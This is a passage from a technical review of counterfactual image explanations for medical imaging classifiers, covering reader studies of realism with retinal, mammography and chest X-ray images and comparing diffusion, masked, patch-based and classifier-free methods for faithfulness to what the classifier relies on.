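In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested the realism of retinal images from a diffusion model by asking participants to identify the generated image among three, rather than to rate realism. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, including some of the study's authors, saw each set of two real images and one generated image for up to 20 seconds. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

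For fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye in colour, ophthalmologists found the diffusion model's images in 36.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), which is consistent with guessing. They found 90.4% of the images from an older method without a diffusion model, so the task was not simply too hard.

The ophthalmologists did better on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They beat chance for every class and spotted 66.7% of the generated healthy scans. When the generator removed severe disease, it replaced the fluid-filled cavities with convincing tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers.

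Ilanchezian and colleagues suspect that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. If so, the uncorrected thickness that made the scans recognizable as generated also correctly showed that the classifier does not use thickness. A generator that corrected it would have passed the test more easily but explained the classifier less well.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated fundus photographs showed diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral. They graded 81% of the real photographs correctly, and 78% of their grades for the generated ones matched the class the image was supposed to show. This suggests that they could recognise the generated lesions as signs of disease. But the researchers had chosen only generated photographs that more than five participants had mistaken for real ones, so the result describes the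 most realistic images. The sample is also too small to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy between real and generated photographs.

It is also unclear which classifier was responsible for the lesions that the ophthalmologists judged. A second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, partly guided the diffusion model. When the ordinary classifier guided the model alone, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. With a second classifier of the same kind, images had gained features of the target class even when the network being explained had random weights.

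Realism ratings need real images for comparison, as a newer study shows. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) replaced marked lesions in mammograms with generated healthy tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, and the generated ones scored slightly lower. The radiologist criticised the low contrast and cropped tissue of the original dataset. Without the real mammograms, the low scores would have looked like a failure of the generator. Six other radiologists rated another 100 generated images, and the scores fell as the replaced area grew. No classifier guided these changes, so the study covers only realism.

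Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used generated chest X-rays to teach diagnosis in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays*. They showed 42 medical students and doctors a real X-ray and two altered versions, and asked which version showed a given condition. Participants answered on a slider, where 50 meant undecided and 100 meant fully correct, and averaged 67. Their confidence averaged 4.68 out of 6, but the more confident participants were not significantly more accurate. These images don't explain a classifier, but the result is a reason not to treat a reader's confidence as evidence of understanding.

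### Plausible pictures and misplaced trust

These studies leave open whether the images show what the classifier relies on. Suppose a generator explained the imagined classifier that detects effusion by a marker in the corner, but cleared the fluid instead of the marker. Radiologists would probably still find its images realistic, related to effusion and helpful. A faithful image, with the marker removed, would do badly if they rated whether the changes relate to the disease. Ratings of relevance measure agreement with medical knowledge, so a high rating is a good sign only if the classifier uses the features that doctors associate with the disease.

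Readers do not reliably notice when an explanation misleads them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large simulation of clinical decision support that included clinical experts, found that explanations in ordinary language led to severe overreliance on the AI. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, so a convincing explanation of wrong advice is particularly hazardous. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Neither result concerns counterfactual images, but a realistic X-ray could plausibly persuade readers at least as much as a paragraph of text.

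Higher trust is an ambiguous result. In a systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* describes a survey on ABELE, which explains skin lesion classifications by showing a generated lesion from another class. Trust rose most among domain experts, who also trusted the classifier less after it had given them wrong advice. This loss of trust is reassuring, but in practice a doctor may not learn that the advice was wrong until much later.

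One advantage of implausible images is that they make readers question the explanation. *MiMICRI* builds counterfactual heart scans by recombining parts of different images. One medical expert objected that the result is "not what a real person looks like", but the images still helped experts reason about the model. *MiMICRI* concludes that an explanation can itself introduce errors, and that readers need to judge it separately from the model. A discriminator removes the visible flaws that would prompt readers to question the explanation.

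Readers' judgements are more useful when combined with other measurements. Žigutytė and colleagues had pathologists describe what changed between original and counterfactual tissue images, and gave experts a blinded test of realism. They also measured changes in the cells, checked the trends with independent classifiers and separated the effect of staining from that of tissue structure. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing, and leave that to future work.

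A reader study could test faithfulness directly if the researchers knew what each classifier relies on. It could use Kumar and colleagues' two pneumonia classifiers, one trained normally and one debiased against the black dot. Readers would see counterfactual images for both, without being told about the dot, and predict how each classifier would respond to real films with the dot added or removed. They could not infer the answer from the direction of the change, and a generator that only drew healthy lungs for both classifiers would not help them predict the responses.

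## Comparisons with diffusion models and with methods that use no generator

Newer methods can produce a realistic image of the same patient without a discriminator or a cycle. Most of them use diffusion models, and one from September 2026 uses no generator. Comparing them with cycle-consistent GANs helps show which problems come from the two constraints and which would arise with any generator.

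### How removing noise makes an image realistic

To train a diffusion model, the software mixes a real scan x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted. It can only do this well if it learns what real scans look like, so an image that it cleans up step by step tends to look real.

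A counterfactual method starts with the patient's scan and adds only part of the noise. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) stops adding noise at step 100 of 200. If a_t is 0.25 at that point, the scan keeps half its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The outline of the chest survives because the noise averages out over large areas, but the network has to redraw thin vessels and small lesions.

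The classifier steers this redrawing. At each step, the network estimates the finished image, the classifier scores the estimate, and the gradient of the score gives the direction that favours the target class. A second gradient gives the direction that reduces the L1 distance to the original. Augustin and colleagues scale both to a length of 1 and shift the image in proportion to

0.1 · (direction towards the target class) + 0.15 · (direction back to the original)

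The classifier scores the denoised estimate because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. When *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* gave one such classifier the noisy image instead, the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class fell from 95% to 37%.

The distance penalty serves the same purpose as the cycle-consistency term, but it compares the counterfactual image with the original directly. No second network has to restore the original, so training doesn't reward the generator for hiding a signal. But the penalty also discourages necessary changes. In their retinal study, Ilanchezian and colleagues tried several weights for it. At a weight of 0.7, 27% of the attempts to turn a diseased retina into a healthy one failed to change the classifier's decision, compared with only 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, the lesions disappeared completely, but the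 blood vessels changed too. The researchers chose 0.5, partly by looking at the images. At that weight, 14% of the attempts failed.

Augustin and colleagues' diffusion model also trains without class labels, so any features of the target class have to come from the classifier. The model never has to match a set of diseased films, which is what made a GAN swap tubes in the invented example. But it does learn which features occur together, so once the classifier's gradient has started to produce an opacity, the model may well add a tube as it removes the remaining noise.

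One result in the retinal study weakly suggests that a diffusion model can make such changes by itself. When guided by the ordinary classifier alone, the model added only faint lesions but still removed existing ones from diseased eyes. The noise probably hid many small lesions, and the model then filled those areas with normal retina.

### Guidance from a second, robust classifier

The faint lesions reflect a general problem. Augustin and colleagues found that guidance from an ordinary classifier produced tiny changes resembling adversarial examples, even when the classifier scored the denoised estimate. They therefore added a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. This training penalises the classifier when small changes to the image alter its output, so it has to rely on larger, visible features, which also appear in its gradient.

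Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues' robust classifier for diabetic eye disease classified 90.0% of fundus photographs correctly, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary one. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for healthy and diseased eyes, fell further, from 80.7% to 74.4%. Ilanchezian and colleagues wanted the ordinary classifier's accuracy and the robust one's clearer gradients, so they combined the two using Augustin and colleagues' method.

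Let v be the direction of the explained classifier's gradient, and let w be the part of the robust classifier's gradient that is perpendicular to v, scaled to a length of 1. When the two gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, the method moves the image along

0.87v + 0.5w

A small step in this direction always raises the explained classifier's score for the target class, so the decision usually changes in the end.

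In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the gradients of the explained classifier and the robust classifier while generating 100 images. The angle was over 60 degrees in about 98% of cases, so the robust classifier contributes at almost every step. Such large angles are unsurprising, because two random directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. In their examples, leaving out the explained classifier changed the images little. They conclude that the changes cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone.

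Although v has the larger weight in the formula, it consists mostly of fine-grained noise that a reader can't see, whereas w contains recognisable shapes. The explained classifier can therefore determine whether the decision changes while the robust one determines much of what the image shows.

This is a serious limitation for a hospital whose classifier is not robust. The two retinal classifiers were trained on the same photographs and probably learned to recognise many of the same lesions, but an audit is most useful when a classifier relies on something unexpected. Robust training discourages reliance on fine texture, so if the hospital's classifier detected disease from the photograph's texture, the combined method could still draw convincing haemorrhages without revealing that reliance.

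Leaving out the robust classifier keeps it from influencing the image, but the auditor is left with a fainter change that may be an adversarial example. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, removing it reduced the share of images that one ordinary network assigned to the target class from 95% to 83%, while agreement from three other networks fell from 36–54% to 5–20%.

As a compromise, Farid and colleagues use a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class and so provides its own direction towards that class. They divide the image into patches and use the explained classifier's gradient only in patches where it is within about 50 degrees of the diffusion model's direction. The method uses no other classifier's gradient, but the diffusion model determines which parts of the explained classifier's gradient are kept. If an effusion classifier relied on a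 marker in the corner and the diffusion model did not associate markers with effusion, the filter would remove the change that the auditor needed to see.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also avoids the robust classifier. It uses a saliency method to choose the region to change, then combines a pruned adversarial attack with a diffusion model.

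### MedDiME and the use of masks

Diffusion methods are slow, especially on large scans. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) speeds them up by editing a compressed code of the image. A pretrained autoencoder reduces the colour values of a 512 by 512 image to 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. The method adds noise up to step 400 of 1,000, then removes it guided by a classifier, with penalties for moving away from the original code.

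A mask M then limits the changes. At each step, the method finds the parts of the code where the classifier's gradient is strongest, 20% of it for skin images and 30% for chest X-rays, and widens the selection slightly. The next code is

M · (guided code) + (1 − M) · (original code with the same amount of noise)

The method puts the original content back outside the mask at every step, so a pacemaker there should remain in the image unless the autoencoder fails to reproduce it. A cycle-consistency term only requires that a second pass can restore the pacemaker.

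Zeng and colleagues compared MedDiME with DiME, the diffusion method it builds on, and with FastDiME and MaskDiME, two faster methods derived from DiME. On skin images, they used each method to change melanomas into moles and back, and to add or remove the rulers that doctors place beside lesions.

| Method | FID, melanoma and mole | Decision changed | FID, ruler | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
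| DiME | 62.4 | 91.8% | 55.5 | 90.1% |
| FastDiME | 36.9 | 95.3% | 41.1 | 89.9% |
| MaskDiME | 33.3 | 93.4% | 34.2 | 91.0% |
| MedDiME | 24.3 | 96.6% | 28.5 | 91.8% |

MedDiME was also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and over 40 times as fast as DiME, and it used between a seventh and a thirteenth of the memory of the other methods. On the ruler task, masking raised the average change in the classifier's output from 0.80 to 0.84.

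These figures measure realism and validity, which are weak evidence of faithfulness, as DiME's results in Bender and colleagues' test showed. The ruler task is closer to a positive control, because the classifier's training target is known and the published examples change mostly the ruler. However, Zeng and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on permuted labels or compare MedDiME with a GAN.

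The mask makes the location of the changes more faithful, but it always lets at least a fifth of the code change. If a classifier relied on a small corner marker, the mask would include the marker and a large area elsewhere, where the generator might also remove the fluid.

The method is also limited in practice because the guiding classifier works on the compressed codes, and Zeng and colleagues train it themselves. To explain a hospital's existing classifier, the method would have to decode the image at every step and pass the gradient back through the decoder, which would make it slower. For chest X-rays, they tested only the removal of pacemakers, because current diffusion models draw them poorly. Singla and colleagues' GAN often lost the same devices.

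Some diffusion methods need no gradient from the classifier. Rahman and colleagues' skin-lesion generator takes clinical features as input and makes the same images for every classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the main content of an image in a short code of typically 512 numbers. The method makes small random changes to the code of one image, records the classifier's outputs, and trains a small network to predict those outputs. The gradient of this network gives a direction that can change the classifier's decision on a whole dataset, including chest X-rays.

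They point out that leading methods often cannot show which visible changes influenced the classifier. To find out, they move gradually from the original to the counterfactual image and add up each pixel's contribution to the change in the classifier's score. The resulting map could show that a tube added in the counterfactual had no effect on the decision, although the tube would still be in the image.

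### Building a counterfactual from the classifier's own evidence

Kelly and colleagues avoid the generator's influence by using a method without one. It starts with scans that the classifier considers diseased. A tool called ReX divides each scan into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them, usually in black, and records which combinations of visible parts preserve the classifier's decision. It subdivides the parts in those combinations and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. Pixels that often appear in the recorded combinations rank highest, and ReX uses this ranking to find a small set that is enough for the decision by itself. In the version that performed best, blanking out this set in the full scan must also reverse the decision.

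The method explains why the classifier considers another scan healthy by finding the most similar diseased scan and taking the pixel values from its explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the area that the explanation covered, and moves the pixels inside it towards those values. For example, if the explanation contains brightness values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel with a value of 0.3 moves first towards 0.5 and later towards 0.6 and 0.8. The method reruns the classifier after each change. If the decision doesn't change before the image reaches a distance limit, the method tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the outline. The same scan always gives the same result. A doctor can also choose where to place the rectangle.

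Kelly and colleagues tested their method on existing classifiers for brain tumours and skin cancer. They used every test image that the classifier had classified as negative, correctly or not, which gave 560 MRI slices and 277 skin images. They compared their method with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, the diffusion autoencoder that Žigutytė and colleagues used in pathology. A counterfactual counted as a success if it changed the classifier's decision and stayed within a given distance of the original image. One of the distance measures was LPIPS, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two images and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

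On MRI, their method succeeded for 85% of the slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, more than any other method at short distances. On skin images, it succeeded for 67% within a distance of 0.48, but both generators succeeded more often at larger distances.

GANterfactual changed the classifier's decision for most of the MRI slices, but its images were very far from the originals. Kelly and colleagues accepted distances up to the 99th percentile of those between different images in the dataset. Measured by pixel differences, none of GANterfactual's MRI images was within this limit. Its images also resembled one another more than the originals did, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that the generator had learned a single simple transformation for all patients. The diffusion autoencoder showed a similar tendency on skin images, but its MRI images varied more than the originals did.

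The cycle-consistency term should have prevented GANterfactual's failure, because a second generator can't reconstruct different patients' images from nearly identical ones unless the first has encoded the differences in a faint signal. Either the term had little effect in this training run, or the generator satisfied it with such a signal. Measuring the reconstruction error before and after compressing the images would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Kelly and colleagues report no such test.

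They also trained both generators with the default settings of the published software. Mertes and colleagues had chosen GANterfactual's settings for 512 by 512 chest X-rays and over 10,000 training images, whereas the skin collection had only 1,250 images, including the test set. The result shows that a cycle-consistent GAN can fail badly when someone uses it on new data without adjusting the settings, as an auditor might well do. It is weaker evidence about how a well-tuned GAN would perform.

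Judging success by distance also favours the new method, because it stops as soon as the decision changes, while GANterfactual is designed to exaggerate. Because the new method changes each scan so little, the edited scans almost inevitably differ from one another about as much as the originals do.

### Does an audit need realistic images?

Kelly and colleagues argue that realism can hide the evidence a classifier uses. For an audit, they want an image close to the original that the model classifies as diseased, even if no doctor would.

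The invented example with tubes supports them, and so do the retinal scans whose uncorrected thickness looked wrong to ophthalmologists but may have explained the classifier correctly. But removing the realism constraint doesn't necessarily make an explanation more faithful, and in Bender and colleagues' test it made the images much less faithful.

Adversarial examples would also easily score best in Kelly and colleagues' comparison, since they change the decision at a distance close to zero. Kelly and colleagues' method has much less freedom than a gradient search, because it can only shift the pixel values in one patch towards those of a real scan. It is therefore unlikely to produce invisible noise. But a flat patch with a smoothed outline may be very unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's decision on such an image means little.

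The patch also keeps only part of the classifier's evidence. ReX finds pixels that are sufficient in their original arrangement, but the method then removes duplicate values and sorts the rest, so only the brightness levels reach the new scan. If the classifier had recognised a tumour by its ragged edge, that edge would be lost, and the patch might change the decision simply because it is bright. ReX also uses largely blank scans to find the sufficient pixels, so the method depends on how the classifier treats unrealistic images.

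Whether an audit needs realism therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. An unrealistic patch that changes the decision reveals a weakness by showing that the classifier is sensitive to such patches, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on anything similar when it reads real patients' scans. Showing that requires an altered scan that stays close to the images the classifier will encounter, except in the feature being tested. DeGrave and colleagues met this requirement without a generator by swapping the side markers between two real X-rays, but few other features are as easy to swap.

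Kelly and colleagues' images may still be more useful to an auditor than a GAN's, because the change is small, local and easy to describe. The researchers leave the question of whether clinicians agree to future work. A quicker check would be to test the patch on a second classifier trained on the same data. If it changed both classifiers' decisions, it would be less likely to exploit a quirk of the first.

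### Using the classifier's own features

Another way to reduce the generator's influence is to let the classifier determine where the counterfactual should lie. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the fact that many classifiers work in two stages. The first stage turns an image into a list of features z, and the second separates the classes with a flat boundary. The nearest point on the other side can then be calculated without any training:

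z_k = z − 2k · s · n

Here s is the distance from z to the boundary, n is a direction perpendicular to the boundary, and k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z. If the classifier originally assigns 95% to the first class and 5% to the second, it assigns 50% to each at k = 0.5, about 35% and 65% at k = 0.6, and 5% and 95% at k = 1.

A generator G still has to turn these features into an image, and Chowdhury and colleagues train it with a discriminator and two forms of cycle-consistency. If F is the first stage of the classifier being explained, G(F(x)) must restore the original image x, and F(G(z_k)) must restore the features z_k. The cycle therefore runs through that classifier instead of a second generator. The second requirement is stricter than an ordinary classifier term because it penalises an image that has the right score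 but produces the wrong features.

The method gives up some image quality in return. A classifier discards information irrelevant to its classification, so images generated from its final features alone were blurred or artificial at higher resolutions. Chowdhury and colleagues had to pass detail from the classifier's earlier layers to the generator and limit the changes to regions marked by a saliency map. Also, if the features don't register tubes, requiring the generator to restore those features won't stop it from drawing a tube.

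Adversarial examples also remain possible, since invisible noise can produce the right features. When the researchers added an ordinary penalty on the distance from the original image, the generator began adding such noise. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images roughly proportional to distances between their features.

To detect any remaining noise, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual image and ran the classifier again. On handwritten digits, Khorram and Li's cycle-consistent method changed every decision before blurring and 79% afterwards, while the new method stayed at 99%. The test was much less informative on microscope images of blood cells, the only medical data in the study, because a plain gradient attack also kept 99% of its successes after blurring. The new method's images from just beyond the decision boundary did too, although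 Chowdhury and colleagues describe their published example of these as adversarial, so surviving a blur is weak evidence that a change is meaningful.

### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) instead leave the classifier out, arguing that its guidance can draw the changes in the image towards its biases, such as shortcuts. This is a defect when the goal is to depict a disease, but an auditor wants the image to reveal those biases.

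Their method encodes scans from two groups, such as healthy brains and brains with tumours, and splits each code into a common part and a part specific to the group. To add a tumour, it combines the common part of a healthy scan with the specific part of a diseased one. When the method was trained with reconstruction losses alone, a separate classifier assigned the intended class to only 53.5% of the swapped images. Adding a discriminator to keep the common part from revealing the group raised this to 63.8%, and adding a further network to keep the common part from predicting the specific part raised it to 93.9%.

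He and Gori compared the final version with methods that a classifier guides, including ACE, which combines adversarial attacks with a diffusion model.

| Method | Decision changed, tumour added | FID | Decision changed, tumour removed | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | 95.3% | 27.5 | 91.4% | 37.5 | 0.25 |
| ACE | 97.7% | 38.6 | 89.5% | 39.4 | 21 |
| DiME | 94.7% | 38.4 | 74.1% | 48.8 | 294 |
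| FastDiME | 90.5% | 32.4 | 69.6% | 51.4 | 16 |

He and Gori's method never used the classifier, but it changed the classifier's decisions about as often as the best guided method did. This is possible because a tumour is a large, visible feature that any accurate classifier is likely to respond to in some way. High validity therefore can't show that an image explains a particular classifier, since their method would produce the same images for any classifier.

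The images are fast to make and more realistic by FID, but they depend on the two groups of scans, not on a classifier. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data don't determine a unique split into common and specific parts. A confounder can also end up in the wrong part. In the tube example, encoding the tube in the common part would make it easier for the discriminator to predict the group, so training would move the tube into the specific part. Adding the disease to a healthy film would then usually add a tube as well.
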